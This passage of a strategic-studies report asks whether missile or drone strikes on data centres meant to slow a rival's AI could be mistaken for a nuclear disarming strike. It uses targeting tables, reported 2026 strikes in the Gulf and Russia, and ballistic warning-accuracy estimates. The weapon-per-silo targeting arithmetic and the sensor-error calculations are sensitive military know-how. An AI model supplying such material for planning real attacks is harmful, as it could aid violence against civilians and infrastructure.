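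The estimate below uses two weapons for each silo and each launch control centre. For every other site, it uses four aim points with two weapons each, as in the illustrative AI salvo. Public sources give no complete list of command posts, warhead stores and warning sites, so the figure of 20 for each country is invented.

| Targets | Number in China | Weapons | Number in the United States | Weapons |
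|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 343 | 686 | 450 | 900 |
| Launch control centres | not counted separately | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Bases for mobile intercontinental missiles | 12 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Bases for the DF-26 | 8 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Submarine ports and shipyards | 3 | 24 | 2 | 16 |
| Bomber bases | 1 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Command posts, warhead stores and warning sites | 20 | 160 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | | 1,038 | | 1,190 |

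Silos account for two thirds of the Chinese total and three quarters of the American one, so the result depends mostly on how many weapons the attacker aims at each silo. One weapon per silo lowers the totals to 695 for China and 740 for the United States, while three raise them to 1,381 and 1,640. The table counts mobile launchers, submarines and bombers only if the attack catches them at their bases.

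A 320-weapon attack on American data centres would be about a quarter the size of a disarming strike on the United States. An attempt to destroy 90 per cent of American compute would use 1,086 weapons, nearly the same number as a disarming strike. The size of the salvo would therefore distinguish a modest AI campaign from a disarming strike fairly well, but would hardly help to distinguish a thorough one.

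A smaller nuclear attack might also make sense to an attacker. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, examine damage limitation, which means destroying part of an opponent's arsenal so that its retaliation does less harm. At two weapons per silo, 320 weapons could target 160 silos, nearly half of China's. Chinese officers therefore could not dismiss a salvo just because it was too small to destroy the whole arsenal.

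Comparing the sizes of attacks is also harder than the table suggests, because satellites detect launches rather than warheads. American submarines each carry about 90 warheads on up to 20 missiles, so ten submarines could deliver 900 warheads, most of what the table requires for China, with no more than 200 launches. An AI strike campaign using 320 conventional missiles with one warhead each would look larger on satellite data. The nuclear attack would look larger only once radars began to distinguish the separate warheads.

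American planners would have a reason to rely on submarines for such an attack on China. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that even the longer-range successor to today's land-based missile could reach China without crossing Russia, and missiles on that path would also alarm Russian officers.

China has too few warheads for the attack on the United States shown in the table. It has 409 warheads for its intercontinental missiles and 72 for its submarines, or 481 in all, barely enough to send one to each American silo. Even the more than 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon forecasts for 2030 would be too few, especially since some of them are for regional missiles. An American officer who trusts these estimates therefore has good reason to doubt that a Chinese salvo of any size is a full disarming strike. A Chinese officer can't rule out a disarming strike by the United States in the same way. The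 American officer would also have less reason for doubt if Russia joined the attack, or if the salvo seemed to be heading only for command posts.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find its mobile weapons. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each of eight American submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 43 per cent chance of sinking all eight. At 50 per cent per submarine, the chance falls to one in 256. A single surviving submarine would still have about 90 warheads. Missiles aimed at fixed points are no use against a submarine on patrol, so the attacker would also need ships, aircraft and its own submarines to follow each American submarine and strike at the right moment.

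China's submarines offer it less protection. They are noisy by American and Russian standards, and satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six at a naval base or shipyard. China depends more on its mobile launchers, which can leave their garages and hide in tunnels spread across mountain ranges. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the 132 intercontinental launchers, a very generous assumption, six or seven would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than one in 800. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles.

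Governments still worry, because an attacker might hope to shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike. *Strategic Conventional Weapons and Stability* describes this fear in Russia. No missile defence could stop a massive Russian first strike, but a future system might cope with the few missiles Russia had left after an attack. Zhang reports a similar concern in China about American counterforce combined with missile defence. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the United States does not intend its present defences to deal with Chinese missiles, but Chinese planners may not want to rely on that.

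The months of threats that would probably precede a strike campaign against AI would make a disarming strike even harder. They would give China time to disperse its launchers and fit warheads to its missiles, and the United States time to disperse its bombers and send more submarines to sea. A government planning to destroy its rival's arsenal by surprise would be foolish to threaten it for months first, so the target could count the threats as evidence that the strikes were aimed at AI rather than at its nuclear forces. However, an attacker might also decide during the crisis to launch a disarming strike it had not planned.

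### Disarming strikes with conventional missiles

If the target somehow learned that the incoming missiles carried conventional warheads, it could rule out a nuclear attack, but not an attack on its nuclear weapons. For well over a decade, analysts have been studying whether conventional missiles could disarm a nuclear power.

Zhao (2011), in *Conventional Counterforce Strike*, estimates how likely American conventional weapons would be to destroy China's theatre (regional) nuclear forces. He argues that such a strike would more probably target these weapons than intercontinental missiles. *China's Underground Great Wall and a Threat of a Conventional Strike* (Science & Global Security, 2011) summarises his work as showing that underground facilities may help protect Chinese missiles from present and next-generation precision weapons. Zhao wrote before China built its new silo fields and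 before the DF-26 took over the regional nuclear role. Because most DF-26s probably have conventional missions, an American attack on them today could be meant to protect bases and ships, to disarm China's nuclear forces, or both.

*Masters of the Air* (Plesch and Galileo, 2024) looks at Russia as well as China. Much of its case concerns reach. It maps the distances from Germany to missile forces in western Russia, for instance, and gives an example of an "easy to reach" target near the Chinese coast. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* adds that modern conventional weapons are accurate enough to threaten silos, and that several hits could disable a silo even if a single hit could not. Cargo aircraft can now release cruise missiles on pallets, which increases the number of weapons that could arrive together.

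Range is the most obvious difficulty in China. Kristensen and colleagues place the three new silo fields beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker would need another weapon to hit 320 of the 343 silos. Cruise missiles are also slow. They fly at about the speed of an airliner and take more than two hours to reach a target 2,000 kilometres away. If the defender detects the attack during that time, or if the first explosions come well before the last, it can launch its remaining missiles.

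The task is also larger because each silo would need several hits. At an illustrative four weapons per silo, China's silos alone would take 1,372 weapons. The attacker would still have to find mobile launchers and submarines. A complete conventional disarming strike on China or the United States therefore looks implausible with present weapons, but a partial one against regional missiles or bases near the coast looks feasible.

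A nuclear power may fear a conventional disarming strike even if specialists doubt it would work, and American planning gives it some reason to. Kristensen and colleagues cite reporting that a 2019 revision of the US strategic war plan made non-nuclear weapons "an equal player". An attacker could also use conventional missiles against the exposed part of an arsenal and nuclear ones against the rest. In *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare*, Sugden (2021) treats conventional attacks on a nuclear power's homeland as a possible feature of great-power war and examines how each side judges the other's nuclear threshold.

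The evidence on China's threshold for using nuclear weapons is mixed. Its declared policy is never to use them first, but Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to do so if someone attacks China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China might also consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that "approximates the strategic effects of a nuclear strike". A government convinced that AI will decide the balance of power might see the loss of its data centres that way. It could then respond with nuclear weapons even if it correctly recognised the strikes as a campaign against AI.

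### The two attacks compared

| Feature | AI strike campaign | Disarming first strike | When the target could see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weapons | From a few dozen to more than a thousand | Around a thousand, or several hundred for a partial strike | Before impact, if sensors can follow the weapons |
| Places hit | Data centres, chip factories, power supply | Silos, missile and bomber bases, submarine ports | Roughly before impact, exactly afterwards |
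| Simultaneity | Optional | Essential for silos and bases | Before impact, from predicted arrival times |
| Command and warning | Little reason to attack them, apart from air defences | Probable early targets | Partly before impact |
| Action against submarines | None needed | A search for every boat at sea | Before launch, if the target notices it |
| Repetition | Likely, as new chips arrive | Mainly a search for surviving launchers | Only after days or weeks |

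A disarming strike would concentrate its weapons more than the AI campaign would. By a rough count, an attacker would send 240 weapons into about 1,100 square kilometres of desert to destroy the largest Chinese silo field, while the illustrative AI campaign would send 320 weapons to 40 sites. A radar that predicts landing points only to within tens of kilometres can't show which building a missile will hit, but it could distinguish these two patterns. The difference would be harder to detect where data centres are close to silo fields, and it may not be visible at all if the attacker uses cruise missiles or gliders.

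An attack that sends no weapons towards the silos can't destroy the missiles in them, but it could still be an attempt to prevent anyone from ordering their launch. Hitting the 20 command, storage and warning sites in the rough count would take 160 weapons, half as many as in the illustrative AI salvo, and an attacker targeting only the country's leaders would need fewer. A small salvo heading for a capital city could therefore cause more alarm than a large one heading for industrial parks, and a salvo that threatened both a data centre and a command post in the same city would be very hard to interpret before it landed.

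Some warning sites have no plausible connection with AI. An attacker trying to destroy American data centres would gain little from hitting a radar in Greenland that watches for ballistic missiles. Air-defence radars might be destroyed in an attack on either AI or nuclear forces, to clear a path for aircraft and cruise missiles. Jamming and cyberattacks are harder to interpret, because they may begin before any launch and leave the target unsure whether its sensors have failed by accident. An attacker who wanted to show that it was not targeting nuclear forces would leave nuclear warning systems alone, so that the target could see that its silos were safe.

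Timing helps distinguish a disarming strike from an attack on AI mainly when the missiles arrive over a long period. Twenty missiles a day for two weeks can't be an efficient way to destroy silos, but three hundred within the same ten minutes could be either kind of attack, since an attacker targeting AI may also prefer one large salvo.

Action against submarines could appear days earlier than anything else in the table, but a government would have trouble interpreting it. Western military officials have said privately that the United States and its allies already try to track Chinese missile submarines as if they were fully armed and on patrol, according to reporting that Kristensen and colleagues cite. More ships and aircraft near the patrol areas might mean preparation for a disarming strike, or precautions by a government that is about to bomb data centres and worries about retaliation.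 Sinking a missile submarine would be much less ambiguous, but if it happened in deep water at the start of a war, commanders ashore might not learn of it for hours.

After impact, the target can see what was destroyed and that the explosions were conventional. It can also check whether its silos, launchers and communications still work, which may matter more to its decision about how to respond than the attacker's motive. Later waves of strikes come too late to influence a decision about launching under attack. They also prove little by themselves, because an attacker trying to disarm the target with conventional weapons might spend weeks hunting mobile launchers. But if the later waves keep hitting half-built data centres and leave the missile brigades unharmed, it becomes very hard to argue that the attack is aimed at the target's nuclear forces.

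## The strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia in 2026

No country has yet bombed a nuclear power's data centres to slow its AI development, but in 2026 four countries bombed data centres for other reasons. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, the United States struck a data centre in Iran, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's. The Ukrainian strikes are the closest comparison, because Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and a warning system built to detect a disarming first strike.

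### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The attack started fires and knocked out banking apps across a region of 50 million people, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Iranian drones also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* dates that attack to March, but Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, dates it to 30 April.

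A Shahed is a propeller-driven drone that explodes on impact. It flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so a 200-kilometre flight across the Gulf takes more than an hour. The defenders would have had less warning than that, since they first had to spot the drones. Neither CNN nor the Council gives a warning time or the number of drones that reached each site.

The explosions damaged the sites, which also lost power and suffered water damage from their fire suppression systems. Six months later, AWS concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the three sites. By then, most of its customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

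Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July, this time with missiles, according to CNN. Iran said Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence. Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Responsible Statecraft connects the attacks to reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS infrastructure, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. AI was therefore part of the background, but Iran was trying to hurt an enemy's war effort and its partners' economies, not to win a race to superintelligence.

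The United States responded by attacking an Iranian data centre. By early August, the two countries had attacked at least five data centres in the region, according to CNN.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres on 23 September, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). By 8 October it had damaged or destroyed centres belonging to at least eight companies. The Russian Defence Ministry justified the strikes by saying the centres processed and relayed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026) reports that the ministry also called the strikes a "forced digital detox".

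The disruption a strike caused depended heavily on backups. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes two attacks on office buildings in Kyiv. After the first, on 25 September, the company Datagroup said all its services were still running from backup sites. The second, a day later, forced a Cosmonova data centre to shut down and interrupted several television channels.

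Ukraine struck back on 8 October. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report from 22 October, lists five Ukrainian strikes in eleven days. The first three hit Yandex, the technology group often compared to Google. The fourth hit Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI, and the fifth hit the social network VKontakte.

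| Date | Place | Owner | Reported damage | AI computing at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Fire, all operations halted | Two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules disabled | None reported |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Whole site offline | Yandex's third supercomputer |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank | Damage to an unfinished building | Planned site of Russia's largest supercomputer |
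| 18 October | Near St Petersburg | VKontakte | Not disclosed | None reported |

The Ukrainian arms company Fire Point said its FP-1 attack drones carried out the strikes at Kaluga and near St Petersburg. Reports on the five attacks give no drone count for any single data centre. h.ua's *У ніч проти 18 жовтня безпілотники масовано атакували Санкт-Петербург і Ленінградську область* (2026) gives a regional figure for the last attack. The governor of the Leningrad region claimed that defenders had shot down 126 drones, though he gave 57 and 95 in other messages, which may have been running totals. The same raid also hit an oil terminal, a substation and a bridge.

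Warning times are unpublished too, but the flights must have been long. Balakovo is about 800 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, so a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would take about four hours to get there. Russia also had good reason to expect attacks on data centres, because it had started attacking them itself two weeks earlier, yet Yandex lost three sites in four days. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defences for such a big country.

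That failure weakens one argument for a single large salvo, which is that a slower attack gives the defender time to prepare. Russia had that time and still couldn't prepare well enough. If other countries would do no better, an attacker could send smaller, less alarming waves instead.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre, but not three. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that after the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites and warned customers that it might have limited room for new cloud resources. Banking, shopping, ride-hailing and AI chatbots suffered lasting disruption, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reports that after the second strike, Yandex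 found it "very difficult" to give a date.

VKontakte and Sberbank both denied any disruption. The internet monitor NetBlocks recorded a fall in VKontakte's connectivity to 56 per cent of normal, although Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike*, notes that the cause was not immediately clear. Sberbank's denial is easier to believe because its site was unfinished. The strikes on Balakovo also killed a woman and damaged several homes, according to *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (The Moscow Times, 2026).

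Ukraine's stated motive was retaliation. "We hit back," President Volodymyr Zelensky said after the first strike. Outside observers came to different conclusions about Ukraine's aim. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the strikes in a wider campaign against Russia's economy. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, describes a series of attacks that appeared to target Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. Meduza could not tell whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre at Sasovo, because it occupies part of a machine-tool plant that serves the defence industry.

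People who could examine the burning buildings and hear the attacker's president explain himself still disagreed about the purpose of the attack. This is discouraging for an attacker who wants its strikes to be read as a warning about AI. Despite their disagreement, however, observers could see that the attack was conventional.

### Did anyone treat the strikes as nuclear?

The official reactions that news outlets reported show no sign of it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Yandex was dealing with the damage and the government was discussing the matter, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков* (2026). Russia's digital ministry was talking to the military about protecting data centres. President Vladimir Putin held a meeting on information security on the day of the Sberbank strike, but the Kremlin denied any connection.

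On 15 October, Putin publicly blamed Ukraine for starting the exchange of strikes and said that it should have "thought carefully about the consequences", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). The consequences he mentioned were Russian attacks on Ukrainian energy and other facilities, including data centres, which is a threat of more conventional bombing.

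Putin could have brought up nuclear weapons. The doctrine he approved in November 2024 allows their use on reliable information that a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed Russia's border. A raid involving more than a hundred drones might fit a loose reading of that wording. Still, public silence is only weak evidence of what officers feared in private, since governments rarely announce their own false alarms.

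The Gulf strikes hardly raise the question of a disarming first strike, because neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear forces to lose and Iran has no nuclear weapons to attack with. The American reaction is more interesting because the United States is a nuclear power and leads the world in AI. After Iran bombed sites belonging to Amazon, one of the largest American technology companies, the United States responded by attacking a data centre. But the Amazon sites were thousands of kilometres from American territory, and their loss did not endanger the American lead in AI.

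The four clues of weapon type, destination, number and political context easily explain Russia's calm. Propeller drones have been hitting Russian refineries and warehouses for so long that another raid is the obvious explanation for a new swarm. They are also far too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, though they can surprise bombers parked in the open, as Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in 2025 showed. Most important, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a Russian officer who detects Ukrainian drones has little reason to suspect that they carry nuclear warheads.

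Where the strikes landed was a less reassuring clue. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that on 9 October Ukraine's General Staff claimed hits on an institute that works on missile launch complexes and a centre for eliminating intercontinental missiles. It also claimed to have hit a plant producing fuel components for cruise missiles, including the Kh-55, which the Soviet Union developed to carry a nuclear warhead. Fire Point announced the Kaluga strike the same day. A suspicious officer could have read these strikes as a combined attack on AI and nuclear forces. But none of the General Staff's three targets was a base for missiles ready to fire, and damaging them would not have stopped Russia from retaliating.

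Sberbank's site at Balakovo is close to a nuclear power station and draws electricity from it. Reuters found no reports of damage there. If a stray drone had caused a release of radiation, Russian leaders might have had to decide whether Ukraine had intended it, and missile-warning radar would not have helped them.

The number of weapons seems to have mattered least. The 126 drones the governor cited outnumber the weapons in the smallest AI strike campaign illustrated earlier, yet they caused no visible nuclear alarm. A hundred ballistic missiles would presumably have had a very different effect, so the number means little unless the target knows what kind of weapon is coming.

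### The effect on AI

AWS customers recovered largely because their data existed somewhere else, or because they could still copy it. Copies protect a bank's records better than they protect a training run, which also needs many available chips. Amazon could offer customers capacity in other parts of the world. Yandex had fewer alternatives, partly because Russian law requires companies to store data inside the country. Ukraine had put critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm from Russian strikes.

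Russia's larger problem is replacing the chips. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020 that Russia can't easily buy because of Western sanctions. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told Reuters that such equipment reaches Russia, but by indirect routes and at a high price. Nine days before the first Yandex strike, Sberbank's chief executive blamed Russia's lag in AI on the shortage of modern chips.

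Neither company has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. If they did, Russia could not count on recovering in the eight months calculated earlier, because that estimate assumes a steady supply of new chips. Sanctions restrict Russia's supply, so an attacker would have less need to bomb chip factories, and a small strike could set Russia back for longer than the same proportional loss would set back the United States.

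The strike on Sberbank hit an unfinished data centre at Balakovo. The company planned to install some 120,000 servers there, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026), which gives early 2027 as the completion date, while The Moscow Times gives 2030. Photographs suggest the building was damaged, but it is not known how long the project will be delayed. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow.

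Klimarev thinks the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race", whereas the Council on Foreign Relations expects minimal effect on the global race. Both could be right, because Russia was never close to leading. Sberbank estimates that Russian models trail the leaders by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at three to five years. The longer estimate seems more plausible, because the best supercomputer at Russia's leading AI company ranks only 101st in the world. Destroying every Yandex data centre would therefore hardly change when anyone reaches superintelligence.

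The attacks in the Gulf may matter more because they could deter investors from building data centres. Responsible Statecraft describes the planned Stargate UAE campus as a 5-gigawatt cluster, comparable to the five largest American sites in Epoch AI's database combined. Iran has explicitly threatened the campus, and the project is now reportedly under review. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. If the UAE scales back the campus because it fears further strikes, the loss of future compute will be far greater than what the drones destroyed.

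A specialist at the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were hesitating over projects and that some insurers were unwilling to cover certain risks. This gives some support to the 2026 model's prediction that private investors would pull back after an attack, but it is weaker evidence for the United States or China, where the government might pay instead.

### Would the same hold between two leading AI powers?

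These attacks are good evidence that a conventional strike can put a data centre out of action without causing visible nuclear alarm, even when the victim has one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals. They also show that the attacker doesn't need a ballistic missile. The Associated Press notes that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre.

None of them, however, was between two nuclear-armed states. Russia and the United States had nuclear weapons, but the countries they attacked, Ukraine and Iran, did not. Ukraine attacked a nuclear power but could not disarm it. A Chinese officer watching an American attack, or an American officer watching a Chinese one, would have to consider that it might be part of a disarming first strike, which Russian officers could rule out when Ukraine attacked.

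All the strikes also took place in ongoing wars. Russia had been fighting Ukraine for more than four years and had seen many drone raids before anyone hit Yandex. The attack that MAIM's proponents have in mind could be the first exchange of fire between two countries, so the target would have no history of raids from which to conclude that this was just another one.

Russia's early-warning satellites may have had nothing to interpret, because a propeller drone has no long, bright rocket burn. The absence of a false alarm is therefore very weak evidence of how well a warning centre would judge several hundred missiles. Distance also limits the comparison. Ukraine shares a land border with Russia, but a propeller drone launched from China can't cross the Pacific to Virginia. An attacker that far away would have to bring drones close to their targets beforehand or use longer-range weapons that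 look more like nuclear ones.

Fire Point describes Kaluga as Yandex's largest data centre, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, while the five largest American sites average about 880. At Ukraine's pace of five sites in eleven days, hitting the roughly 246 sites that hold nine tenths of American compute would take almost eighteen months. If new chips kept arriving at the rate assumed earlier, the United States would by then have about three times as much compute as when the attacks began. Ukraine could perhaps have gone faster, since it sent only some of its drones at data centres. But an attacker that needs to destroy data centres faster than the United States builds them would have to hit many more sites each week, which would be hard to do with raids as small and familiar as the ones Russia experienced in October.

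## A Chinese missile campaign against American data centres

Most American compute is far inland, so missiles launched from China would need intercontinental range to reach it. Nearly all Chinese missiles with that range are nuclear. In the IAPS restatement of the MAIM thesis, Oscar Delaney observes that China does not seem to have a way to strike with its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. He thinks this might make China especially reluctant to fire them at data centres, because American leaders could mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

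China may nonetheless have the stronger motive to attack. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the 2026 model of strikes on compute, predicts that China would lose an AI race because the United States has far more compute and can cheaply restrict China's supply of chips. Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months if it expected American superintelligence to disempower it. He considers cyberattacks much more likely than missiles, but adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

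### Which missiles could reach

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that China has 28 DF-41 launchers and 12 DF-5Bs. A DF-41 can carry up to three warheads and a DF-5B up to five, so together they could deliver 144. If China replaced all of these with conventional warheads and used eight per site, as in the illustrative campaign, it could strike 18 sites. By the earlier estimates, the 18 largest sites hold about a quarter of American compute, which the United States could replace in roughly three months. The conversion would remove more than a third of the nuclear warheads on China's land-based intercontinental missiles.

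A larger campaign would use up most of China's intercontinental missiles. China has about 400 and will have about 700 by 2035, according to an American intelligence assessment reported by The Washington Times (2025). Firing 320 of the current missiles would leave about 80 to deter retaliation when China had most reason to expect it.

American officers would also have a technical reason to assume these missiles were nuclear. China designed them to carry warheads of several hundred kilotons, for which a miss of a few hundred metres hardly matters. A conventional warhead that missed by that much would probably leave the data centre standing.

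The Pentagon has been watching for a conventionally armed Chinese ICBM for several years. TWZ's *China May Acquire Conventionally Armed ICBMs* quotes a senior American defence official who said such a missile would give China's Rocket Force its first conventional means of striking the United States. The official thought this raised questions about "risks to strategic stability". By 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), the Pentagon was reporting that China was developing a conventional intercontinental missile that could threaten the continental United States, Hawaii and Alaska.

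A year later the Department of War listed the DF-27 among China's fielded conventional weapons and classed it as an intercontinental missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. Erickson (2025) notes in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* that this makes China the first country publicly assessed to have fielded a conventionally armed intercontinental missile.

The DF-27's range is too short for most of the targets. The shortest path from China is about 7,000 kilometres to Seattle, 8,500 to Cheyenne in Wyoming, 8,900 to Omaha in Nebraska and 9,600 to Northern Virginia. A DF-27 could reach the Pacific Northwest, but not the data centres of Texas, the central plains or the east coast. It could also reach the silos in Montana that hold Minuteman missiles, the American land-based nuclear force. American officers who identified a DF-27 would therefore know that it might carry a conventional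 warhead, but not whether it was heading for a data centre or a missile silo.

They couldn't be sure it was conventional either. Erickson quotes the Pentagon's 2024 report, which listed nuclear payloads among the DF-27's possible options, but the 2025 list gives only land-attack and anti-ship roles. Kristensen and colleagues call the missile dual-capable but assign it no warheads in their count of Chinese nuclear forces. They suspect it may end up with a conventional role, since China's longer-range missiles can already deliver nuclear warheads that far.

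China has not said how many DF-27s it has. American intelligence judged in 2023 that China had probably fielded limited numbers in 2022, and a video that appeared in 2026 reportedly showed three launchers driving through a city south of Beijing. The growth of China's DF-26 force suggests how fast it could add more. China went from 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018 to about 300 in 2025, or about 40 more a year, and has 550 missiles for them. If it added DF-27 launchers at that pace, with as many missiles for each, it would have 320 missiles in a little over four years. It would have only about 175 launchers by then, so it would have to fire the missiles in at least two waves.

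The DF-26 also shows why the United States might distrust an assurance that every DF-27 is conventional. Some analysts have described a "fast switch" that lets crews swap nuclear and conventional warheads, perhaps even after loading the missile onto its launcher. Kristensen and colleagues think the special equipment and personnel needed for nuclear missions probably limit such swaps. But they report that one DF-26 brigade has both nuclear and conventional missions, and warn that the United States could mistake a conventional launch against one of its regional bases for a nuclear attack. They think even launch preparations could provoke American retaliation or preemption. The DF-26 can reach Guam but not the American mainland, and a similar mistake about a strike on the mainland would involve far more missiles.

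### What American warning would see

A missile takes about half an hour to fly from China to the central United States. American infrared satellites would probably detect the launches within a minute or two, and the launch points would already give some evidence of whether the missiles were nuclear. Missiles from the silo fields in China's northern deserts would almost certainly be nuclear types. Missiles from mobile launchers would be harder to identify, although the brightness and duration of the rocket burn might help distinguish a DF-27 from a DF-41.

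The first launch could be a warning shot. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed DF-31B about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, and the Department of War believes the Chinese military sees such launches as a way to deter an opponent in a crisis or war. If dozens more missiles followed towards North America, a warning shot would soon stop being a plausible explanation.

The satellites would have a fairly good count of the missiles by the time the motors burn out, three to five minutes after launch. Suppose American intelligence believes that China has 50 conventional missiles of intercontinental range, an invented figure, and the satellites count 320 launches. The officers could then conclude, without identifying a single missile, that at least 270 are of types the United States regards as nuclear. With the forces China appears to have now, a campaign large enough to slow American AI for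 long would be too large to pass for a conventional attack.

China could announce that it had fitted conventional warheads to its nuclear missiles, but the United States would have only China's word for it. China notified the United States before the 2024 test, but it had suspended the two countries' arms control talks earlier that year. The Department of War reports that China has shown no interest in a regular system of launch notifications.

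Washington would be more likely to mistake the campaign for a nuclear attack on cities or the national leadership than for a disarming first strike. Officers could doubt that China was attempting a disarming strike, because its nuclear stockpile is small and the United States has submarines at sea. But even without disarming the United States, 320 warheads could destroy its largest cities.

Russian officers would be watching too. The shortest path from China's desert silo fields to Omaha crosses Siberia and the Arctic, so the missiles would at first fly towards Russia. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of some ballistic missile launches. A similar notice before an attack might calm Moscow, but China would have to trust the Russians not to warn the United States.

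### How precisely a warning centre could predict the landing points

Until radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland pick up the missiles, predictions of where they will land depend mostly on the satellites' estimate of their speed and direction when their motors burn out. A missile on an efficient path to a target 10,000 kilometres away has a burnout speed of about 7,200 metres per second. An error of 10 metres per second, or about a seventh of one per cent, moves the predicted landing point by about 60 kilometres. An error of a tenth of a degree in direction moves it sideways by about 11 kilometres.

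Predictions improve as the missile approaches. With ten minutes left, the same error of 10 metres per second moves the predicted landing point by only about 10 kilometres, and radar may have measured the speed better by then. The United States does not publish the accuracy of its warning sensors, but the calculation shows how accurate they would have to be in three regions where data centres are close to places that matter in a nuclear war. The table gives approximate distances from the city centre or, in Northern Virginia, from the middle of the data centre cluster.

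| Region | Sensitive place nearby | Distance | Speed error at burnout that would move the prediction that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | Headquarters base of a Minuteman wing | 5 km | 0.8 m/s |
| Omaha | US Strategic Command | 15 km | 2.5 m/s |
| Northern Virginia | Washington | 40 km | 7 m/s |

Even around Cheyenne, which looks like the most dangerous case on a map, a warning centre could rule out an attempt to destroy the missile field by counting the incoming missiles, without knowing exactly where any of them would land. The base on the city's western edge is responsible for 150 silos in Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, the nearest of them some tens of kilometres from the city. An attacker using two weapons per silo would send 300 weapons into an area of roughly 25,000 square kilometres, whereas the AI campaign would send eight to each site. A count of eight or sixteen missiles heading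 for the Cheyenne area would therefore be far too low for an attack on the silos. The missiles might still be aimed at the base, but destroying it would not disarm the missile wing, because launch crews work in 15 control centres scattered among the silos.

An attack on an AI site in Omaha would be harder to interpret. Strategic Command directs American nuclear forces from a headquarters just south of the city. The rough count of a disarming strike allowed eight weapons for a command post, the same number as for an AI site, so the number of missiles would not help to distinguish the two attacks. The officers would have to rely on the predicted landing points, which may not be accurate enough until late in the flight. Averaging the estimates from eight tracks would cut independent errors by almost two thirds, but would not reduce an error that affected them all.

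Northern Virginia has the densest cluster of data centres in the United States, and missiles aimed at it could at first appear to be heading for the White House or the Pentagon. A president who feared being killed within 20 minutes would have a reason to decide quickly whether to retaliate, even if the nuclear forces themselves were safe.

The pattern of predicted landing areas across the whole country would help American officials judge the purpose of the attack. If 37 of 40 areas contained data centres and no nuclear or command sites, the other three would probably be part of the same campaign. But an attacker could hide an attempt to kill the American leadership among strikes on data centres. China could make its purpose clearer by not striking Omaha and Northern Virginia, but this would leave a good deal of compute intact. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should favour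 building data centres away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, which would spare China this choice.

All this assumes that the missiles follow a ballistic path, but the DF-27 can probably carry a hypersonic glider. In a developmental test that American intelligence described in February 2023, one flew about 2,100 kilometres in 12 minutes. A glider that seemed to be heading for Seattle could turn towards the silos in Montana, so the officers might not know its target until the last minutes.

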